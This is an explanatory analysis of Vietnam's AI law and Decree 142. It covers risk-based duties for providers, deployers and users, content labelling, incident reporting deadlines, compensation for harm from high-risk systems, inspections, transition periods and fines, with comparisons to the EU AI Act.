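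After the assessment, the provider publishes the results on the portal. The process must be repeated after an incident or a significant change to the system's functions or data sources. Article 13 of the law doesn't specify who must repeat the assessment when a deployer caused the change. Viet An Law writes that both providers and deployers must conduct assessments, but the article's rule on self-assessment names only the provider. A bank that wants to retrain its lending program should first agree with the software company on who will repeat the assessment, since the company may refuse to vouch for a model the bank has changed.

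Small firms and start-ups can get help with costs, free model dossiers and self-assessment tools. The authorities may also relax some duties in a regulatory sandbox, which is a supervised trial. The authorities can later use the trial's results when deciding whether to recognise a conformity assessment. VCI Legal stresses that the relief covers only the approved test and does not permit commercial use.

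Decision 33 sets deadlines for meeting these requirements, separate from the law's deadlines for older systems. High-risk systems in operation before 15 August 2026 have until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance, and until 1 March 2027 in other sectors. Systems that start operating within six months after 15 August also have until 1 March 2027, whatever their sector. A hospital that started using a surgical robot on 14 August would therefore have about a year to comply, but only about half that if it started two days later. The older systems may keep running in the meantime unless an authority finds a serious risk and orders a suspension or shutdown.

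### Running a high-risk system

Article 14 of the law and Article 15 of Decree 142 separate the duties that the October drafts had lumped together.

| | Provider | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Maintains a risk management system | Monitors operation and limits risks within its control | Follows safety measures |
| Data | Governs training, test and operating data | Keeps data safe and confidential | None listed |
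| Records | Keeps technical files and logs | None listed | None listed |
| Human oversight | Designs the system for it | Keeps people able to intervene | None listed |
| Limits of use | Tells the deployer the purpose, safe conditions and known risks | Stays within them | Follows procedures and makes no unauthorised changes |

Suppose again that a software company sells a bank the program that lends without an officer's approval. While designing the program, the company must identify risks to rights, safety, security and the public interest, and choose measures against them. It must also ensure that the training, test and evaluation data are of good quality, suitable and representative, to the extent needed to limit risks from the data. If most past borrowers in the data lived in Hanoi, the company ought to check how well the program scores farmers in the Central Highlands.

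The bank doesn't have to repeat that work, but it must keep to the company's stated purpose and conditions, watch for deviations and act when it sees a new risk. For instance, it could not start using the credit scores to choose which of its own employees to promote. Both the company and the bank must also publish the general information that replaced the right to an explanation in the October drafts. A branch employee who works with the program has only a user's duties.

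The law requires the provider to keep logs to the extent necessary for the conformity assessment and later inspections, but a program running on the bank's servers usually stores its logs there. Article 14 does not expressly require the bank to keep those logs or pass them on, so the provider has to secure access by contract. Under the EU Act, by contrast, providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control, normally for at least six months.

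The law requires that people remain able to intervene in all AI decisions, yet several systems are on the list because they act without human approval. A loan program can decide first and still meet this requirement, provided that somebody at the bank can stop it or reverse the result. The requirement is harder to reconcile with the entry on systems that make final decisions on applications in ethnic and religious affairs without the competent authority's review. Rahmat Lim & Partners describe a principle that AI must not improperly replace or take over the powers of the competent authorities. Being on the list subjects a system to stricter duties but does not authorise every use of it, so a department that ran such a system could pass the conformity assessment and still be acting unlawfully.

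### Medium and low risk

Apart from the dossier and the notice, most duties for medium-risk systems concern transparency. On request, during an inspection or when there are signs of trouble, the provider must explain to the authorities the system's purpose, how it works in general terms, its main input data and its safety measures. The deployer is accountable for operating the system, controlling risks and protecting people's rights. Users must follow the rules on notices and labels.

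The medium level is hard to apply to chatbots. Article 11 requires providers to design any system that interacts directly with people so that users know it is AI. A chatbot that does this properly no longer misleads anyone, so its provider might rate it as low-risk and skip the dossier. The medium level would then cover mostly systems that break Article 11, which can't be its purpose. It is safer for providers to assess whether people could be misled without the notice, and to describe the notice in the dossier as a protective measure.

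Providers and deployers of low-risk systems must account for them only if there are signs of a legal violation or an effect on someone's rights or interests. The law encourages but does not require them to publish basic information. Users may use such systems for any lawful purpose and are personally responsible for what they do.

### Notices and labels

Article 11 applies at every risk level, so the provider and deployer of even a low-risk image generator have labelling duties. The provider must put a machine-readable mark, such as a digital watermark or metadata, on audio, images and video that the system generates. The deployer must tell the public when AI-generated or AI-edited content could mislead them about whether events or people are real. The deployer must also put a clearly recognisable label on audio, images or video that imitate a real person's appearance or voice or recreate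 a real event.

AI-generated text doesn't need a machine-readable mark, but it sometimes needs a notice. If a newspaper publishes an invented, AI-written account of a flood with a synthetic photograph, it should tell readers that both are AI-generated. In films and other creative works, the label may be discreet so that it doesn't spoil the work.

Viet An Law lists four exemptions from the deployer's visible label:

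- technical improvements that don't alter the nature or context of the material;
- correction, summary or translation of text that doesn't distort the original;
- material that stays within an organisation;
- research and testing in a controlled environment.

Decree 142 leaves the display format to deployers, according to *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) from the regulatory news service MLex. VCI Legal says the labelling rules applied from 1 May without a grace period.

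Someone who makes a fake video of a friend for a private joke is not a deployer, so they don't have to add a visible label. The provider's hidden mark should still be in the file, and Article 7 forbids anyone from erasing it. If the video later spreads beyond the friends, the mark may be the only sign of its origin.

### Models that somebody else trained

Article 14 lists duties for providers, deployers and users of high-risk systems, but none for developers. A foreign laboratory whose model is used in a Vietnamese product still has the law's general duties on data and safety, but it doesn't have to prepare a classification dossier, because Decree 142 doesn't classify models on their own.

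One English version of the decree seems to contradict this. In Nam Dương's *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*, Clause 4 of Article 15 requires "the developer" of a high-risk system to manage risk during deployment and operation, following the provider's technical guidance. This is almost certainly a mistranslation, and the word should be "deployer". A developer normally works before the provider in the chain and would have no reason to follow its operating guidance. The next clause also assigns the details of the same task to "the implementing party", the newspaper's term for a deployer. Tilleke & Gibbins attribute these duties to deployers too.

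The provider has to document a model it did not train. Decree 142 limits this disclosure to information the provider can lawfully access and control. A company that rents a model over the internet can describe its own product, its tests and whatever the laboratory that trained it has published, and say that it doesn't know what the training data contained. A stricter rule would have been hard on small Vietnamese firms, which can't force a large foreign laboratory to open its records.

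However, the limit leaves the ministry without information that nobody else has to give it now that the October rules on general-purpose models are gone. A provider that asks its supplier fewer questions also has less to put in its dossier.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse for the provider of a high-risk system, because the limit applies to what the provider must disclose, and the duty to manage data quality is separate. The law qualifies that duty with the words "within technical capacity", and a provider that has never seen the training data can't correct it. But it controls its own test data. The lending company could run the rented model on applicants from different provinces, ages and incomes, compare the errors and restrict the program's use where the results are poor. It could also make documentation and notice of updates a condition of the contract, or choose another model. If it did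 none of these things, it would struggle to show that it had managed the risk at all.

### Foreign providers

A foreign company that provides a high-risk system in Vietnam must have a legal contact point there. If the system needs outside certification, the company must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative in the country. Foreign providers of medium-risk systems need none of these, but they must still file the dossier and notify the ministry.

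Tilleke & Gibbins found that Decree 142 does not clarify how far the stricter requirement extends, which leaves its application to cross-border AI services unclear. A company that signs a contract with a Vietnamese airport for an air-traffic system is plainly providing it in Vietnam. It is less clear whether a company abroad is providing its system in Vietnam if it never advertises there but accepts a Vietnamese customer who signs up on its website. The law also doesn't specify what powers a contact point must have or whether an outside law firm could serve as one.

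The requirement follows the brand, so a foreign maker needs no representative for sales that a Vietnamese distributor makes under its own name.

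## Duties after an incident, compensation and enforcement

Article 12 of the law, which covers incidents, applies at every risk level. Once the medical-image reader starts missing tumours, its provider, the hospital and the doctor all have duties, even if the reader is low-risk.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(8) defines a serious incident as an event during a system's operation that causes significant harm, or a risk of it, to life, health, human rights, property, cybersecurity, public order or the environment. An event that disrupts an information system critical to national security also counts. If a self-driving bus fails to brake at a crossing and a pedestrian jumps clear unhurt, that is still a serious incident because the bus could easily have killed someone.

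The OECD would call the same event a hazard. In its terminology, an AI incident leads to actual harm, and an AI hazard could plausibly lead to an incident. The 2024 text of the EU Act also requires actual harm. It covers a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious harm to property or the environment;
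- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

Decree 142 appears to bring Vietnam closer to the EU. According to Viet An Law, Article 19 of the decree covers events that cause death or severe harm to health, significant property damage or disruption to an organisation, serious infringement of rights, or severe disruption of public and essential services or effects on security and public order. This list does not include environmental damage or a mere risk of harm. Tilleke & Gibbins gives a similar list but introduces it with "include", so it may not be complete.

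A decree can't remove part of a statute's definition, but Article 12(5) lets the Government match reporting duties to the severity of an incident. The best reading seems to be that the decree's fixed deadlines apply only to actual harm, while the bus company must still notify the authorities "promptly" of a near miss under Article 12. This reading makes the two texts compatible. A company that didn't report near misses would be relying on the decree over the statute, which outranks it.

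Ordinary errors are harder to classify. Every image-reading program misses some tumours, and neither text excludes errors within the rate the maker has stated. If a missed tumour delays treatment by a year, the harm may well be severe, but it is debatable whether the program caused it when a doctor also looked at the scan. An update that doubles the number of missed tumours is a much clearer case. The maker may notice the increase only by comparing results from several hospitals, so it needs them to report individual misses.

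### Who does what

Article 12(2) requires developers and providers to repair, suspend or recall the system promptly and to notify the authorities at the same time. Deployers and users must record the incident, give prompt notice and help with the repair. The article doesn't specify whom they must notify. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires users to tell the deployer, and Tilleke & Gibbins write that deployers must inform both the provider and the authorities.

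A foreign laboratory that hosts its model can cut off access within minutes, although this would also stop every other product that depends on the model. A laboratory that published its model for download can't recall the copies. The law doesn't distinguish between these cases, but it would make little sense to require a developer to do something it can't do.

The law does not list suspension among the deployer's duties, even though the hospital can usually switch the program off faster than anyone else. The general duty in Article 12(1), which requires all four parties to detect and fix incidents promptly, should fill this gap. A hospital that knew the program was missing tumours and kept using it while waiting for an update would struggle to defend itself.

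The authorities verify reports and give guidance, and they can order a suspension, recall or new assessment. The law doesn't specify when a suspended system may start again. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after an incident, but the image reader has no equivalent step.

This omission is common. *The Law of Stop* surveys forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when to resume. The paper also analyses 1,213 incidents of AI harm, coded by two language models, and finds that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms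 and for AI agents. Article 12 gives Vietnamese officials the legal power to stop a system, which may be enough to halt a lending program but would do less to stop an agent already running on servers in several countries.

### The reporting deadlines

The law's term "promptly" is open to interpretation, but Decree 142 adds fixed deadlines. According to Viet An Law, which gives the most detailed account, the provider files a preliminary report on a prescribed form through the national AI portal, or the deployer does so if the provider can't be reached. The report is due within 72 hours after confirmation of the incident if there is an emergency or a loss of control, and within five working days for other serious incidents. A report on the results of the repair is due within 15 days of the preliminary report.

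Other accounts differ on who must report. Tilleke & Gibbins write that both providers and deployers must report, while VCI Legal mentions only providers. Viet An Law's version is plausible because the EU Act has a similar rule for a deployer that can't reach the provider. Still, a hospital shouldn't rely on that version. The hospital should notify the company immediately and file its own report unless the company quickly shows that it has filed one.

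Sources also disagree over whether the 72 hours begin when an incident is discovered or when it is confirmed. MLex counts from discovery, which is the safer reading. If a hospital notices a fault on Monday morning and confirms it on Wednesday morning, the deadline is Thursday morning on the first reading and Saturday morning on the second. Viet An Law adds that the parties must confirm an incident as soon as they have enough initial information, without waiting for a full investigation, so a slow internal inquiry doesn't delay the deadline much.

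The accounts also don't define "emergency". On Viet An Law's account, a fatal error in a program that the hospital has already switched off could fall under the longer deadline, but VCI Legal applies the 72-hour deadline to serious incidents that cause loss of life, property damage or significant privacy violations. The longer deadline of five working days can stretch to about two weeks over Tết, while the 72-hour period includes holidays. A provider has little reason to risk using the longer deadline after a death.

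| | Vietnam | EU Act, Article 73 (2024 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All risk levels | High-risk |
| Shortest deadline | 72 hours, for emergencies and loss of control | 2 days, for critical infrastructure and widespread infringements |
| Death | 72 hours or five working days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | Five working days | 15 days |
| Follow-up report | Within 15 days of the first | No fixed deadline |

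The EU deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, but the provider must report sooner if it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. The EU Act also avoids some double reporting by requiring reports only of fundamental-rights breaches for AI medical devices and leaving injuries to the legislation on devices. In Vietnam, according to Tilleke & Gibbins, a report under Decree 142 doesn't replace any report required by cybersecurity, data-protection or sector rules. A hospital whose program misreads scans and leaks them may therefore have to report the same event several times.

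The parties must also preserve relevant logs and data. Viet An Law notes that filing a report is not an admission of fault, which should make companies less reluctant to report early.

The final decree gave businesses longer incident deadlines than earlier drafts had, MLex reports. Consultation on the draft decree began on 9 February 2026, three weeks before the law took effect, according to the regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert. The software industry association BSA complained that the drafting seemed rushed and that a start date of 1 March would leave companies too little time to comply.

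### Who compensates the injured person

Under Article 29(1), anyone who breaks the law and causes damage must pay compensation under civil law. Under Article 29(2), if a high-risk system causes damage even though people managed, operated and used it according to the rules, the deployer must compensate the injured party. The deployer may then ask the provider, the developer or others involved to reimburse it.

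This rule does not cover a patient whose tumour the image reader missed, because that system isn't on the high-risk list. The patient would have to show that somebody broke a duty, or rely on the ordinary law on medical treatment and defective products. If a surgical robot injured the same patient, the hospital would owe compensation even if it had followed every rule. The list therefore affects what a patient must prove, and patients are unlikely to know which machines are on it.

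Article 29 closely resembles Article 601 of Vietnam's 2015 Civil Code, which makes the owner of a "source of extraordinary danger", such as a motor vehicle or a power line, pay for damage even when not at fault. Both articles have much the same two exemptions. Under Article 29, the deployer pays nothing if the damage was entirely the injured party's own intentional fault, or if it occurred through force majeure or in an emergency. Because the first exemption requires intent, a careless patient can still recover damages.

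Lao Động's *Exemption from compensation for damage arising from high-risk artificial intelligence systems* translates the second exemption as covering "emergency situations". The corresponding term in the Civil Code is much narrower, covering someone who can avert an immediate danger only by causing a smaller harm. A hospital might misread the translation as including every operation in its emergency department. A hidden software fault is unlikely to count as force majeure, since that would exempt many of the accidents the rule is meant to cover.

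The case for making the hospital pay first is practical. The patient knows which hospital performed the operation, but probably not who trained the robot's vision model or which company changed it last. The hospital is in Vietnam, chose the machine and can insure against accidents. It also has the contract and technical contacts to seek repayment from the maker. Article 14 encourages but doesn't require providers and deployers to take out liability insurance.

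However, a district hospital may have much less money than the robot's maker, and it must pay before it knows whether it will get anything back. In the Vietnam Government Portal's translation, the claim for reimbursement is "subject to any agreement between the parties". This could mean that a contract may limit the claim, or that the hospital has a claim only if a contract provides for one. Either way, a large supplier could use its standard terms to leave the cost with the hospital.

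The patient's need for a single, easily found defendant seems the stronger consideration. The weakness is in the second step, when the hospital seeks reimbursement from its suppliers. A right to reimbursement that suppliers couldn't exclude by contract would protect hospitals without requiring patients to sue a foreign laboratory. Until such a right exists, a hospital should negotiate reimbursement before it buys the robot. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive instead directs the first claim to the manufacturer, which is liable without fault, though the injured person normally has to prove a defect. The directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

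The word "managed" in Article 29(2) creates another difficulty. Article 14, on the management of high-risk systems, includes the provider's duties on data and design. If the robot's maker neglected those duties, someone could argue that the parties had not managed the system according to the rules, so Article 29(2) did not apply. The patient would then lose the easy claim against the hospital because the maker had broken the law. A court could avoid this odd result by considering only whether the deployer had followed the rules.

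If an outsider hacks a system of any risk level, the hacker must pay for the damage. A deployer or provider is jointly liable if it was at fault in letting the attack happen. This can be worse for the patient than an ordinary malfunction, because hackers are hard to find and the hospital may have had good security and so not be at fault. The hospital also has a reason to blame an unexplained failure on an intruder, so who pays could depend on the logs.

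### Inspection and suspension

Article 28 lets inspectors demand those logs, technical files, training data and anything else they need to find the cause of an incident or decide who is liable. Their requests must be necessary and proportionate, but can go well beyond the contents of the classification dossier. It is less clear whether they can demand source code. Article 14 says providers don't have to disclose it when they account for their system, but Article 31 lists it among the material that officials must keep confidential, which implies that they may sometimes receive it.

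Inspections depend on a system's risk level. The authorities inspect high-risk systems periodically and whenever there are signs of a violation. For medium-risk systems, they use reports, random checks and independent assessments. They inspect low-risk systems after an incident or complaint, or when safety requires it. If an inspection reveals a false or inaccurate declaration, the authorities must require a new classification, more documents or a temporary suspension.

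Inspection findings are public, subject to other legislation. They could help the surgical patient's hospital recover its money. They could matter even more to the image reader's patient, who has to find out what went wrong.

### Systems already in use

Article 35 of the law gives providers and deployers extra time to comply for systems that were running before 1 March 2026. They have until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance, and until 1 March 2027 in other fields. A hospital that installed the image reader in January 2026 therefore has until 1 September 2027. The authority may still suspend or shut down a dangerous system in the meantime, as it may under Decision 33, which has its own deadlines for high-risk systems.

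According to Viet An Law, organisations using the transition period first had to file a notice and a compliance plan on the portal within 60 days of the decree's effective date, before 30 June 2026. The portal did not open until 28 August, so nobody could have filed there on time.

Article 35 postpones "compliance obligations" without listing them. Read literally, the phrase could include incident reports, so a hospital with an older system might not have to report a death until September 2027. Relying on that reading would be unwise, since the authority's power to suspend older systems would be of little use if nobody told it about accidents. The duty to compensate under Article 29 probably already applies to older systems, because it is a consequence of causing damage and not a compliance task.

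### Fines

The law sets no scale of fines and leaves the details to the Government. Decree 142 doesn't set one either, according to the software vendor AesirX's *Decree 142/2026/NĐ-CP AI Law Compliance*. The most likely source of one is Decree 401/2026, which covers violations in the digital technology industry and takes effect on 22 December 2026, according to Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026).

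Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) gives the maximum fines as 100 million dong for individuals and 200 million (a little under US$8,000) for organisations. Failing to supply or share data for the industry's database carries a fine of 10 to 60 million dong. Deliberately obstructing lawful activity in the industry, or assisting unlawful activity, carries a fine of 90 to 140 million. Neither range corresponds to a breach of a role's duties under the AI law, such as a provider failing to file a dossier or a deployer omitting a label.

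It is unclear whether Decree 401 covers violations of the AI law. Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) has the keyword "AI violations", which suggests the decree might. But the AI law repealed the AI chapter of the Law on Digital Technology Industry, so a decree on that industry is not the obvious place for AI penalties.

If the 200 million dong maximum does apply, it will be a minor expense for a large provider. The EU Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for most breaches by providers and deployers. In Vietnam, a suspension or a compensation claim would usually cost a company far more than the fine.

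Other decrees may apply to an AI company. Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 330* (2026) covers penalties for breaches of cybersecurity and data-protection rules, which could apply if a lending program exposed its applicants' records. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Quy định về xử phạt vi phạm quy định trong cơ chế* (2026) reports that Decree 415/2026, on science and technology, includes penalties for breaking the rules of controlled trials. These penalties may affect companies in the AI sandbox, because Article 21 of the AI law places the sandbox under the legislation on science, technology and innovation.

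The portal publishes the outcome of violation cases, but Article 8 of the law only requires it to receive incident reports, not to publish them. A hospital considering the image reader could therefore learn that its provider had paid a fine, but might not learn that other hospitals had reported missed tumours.
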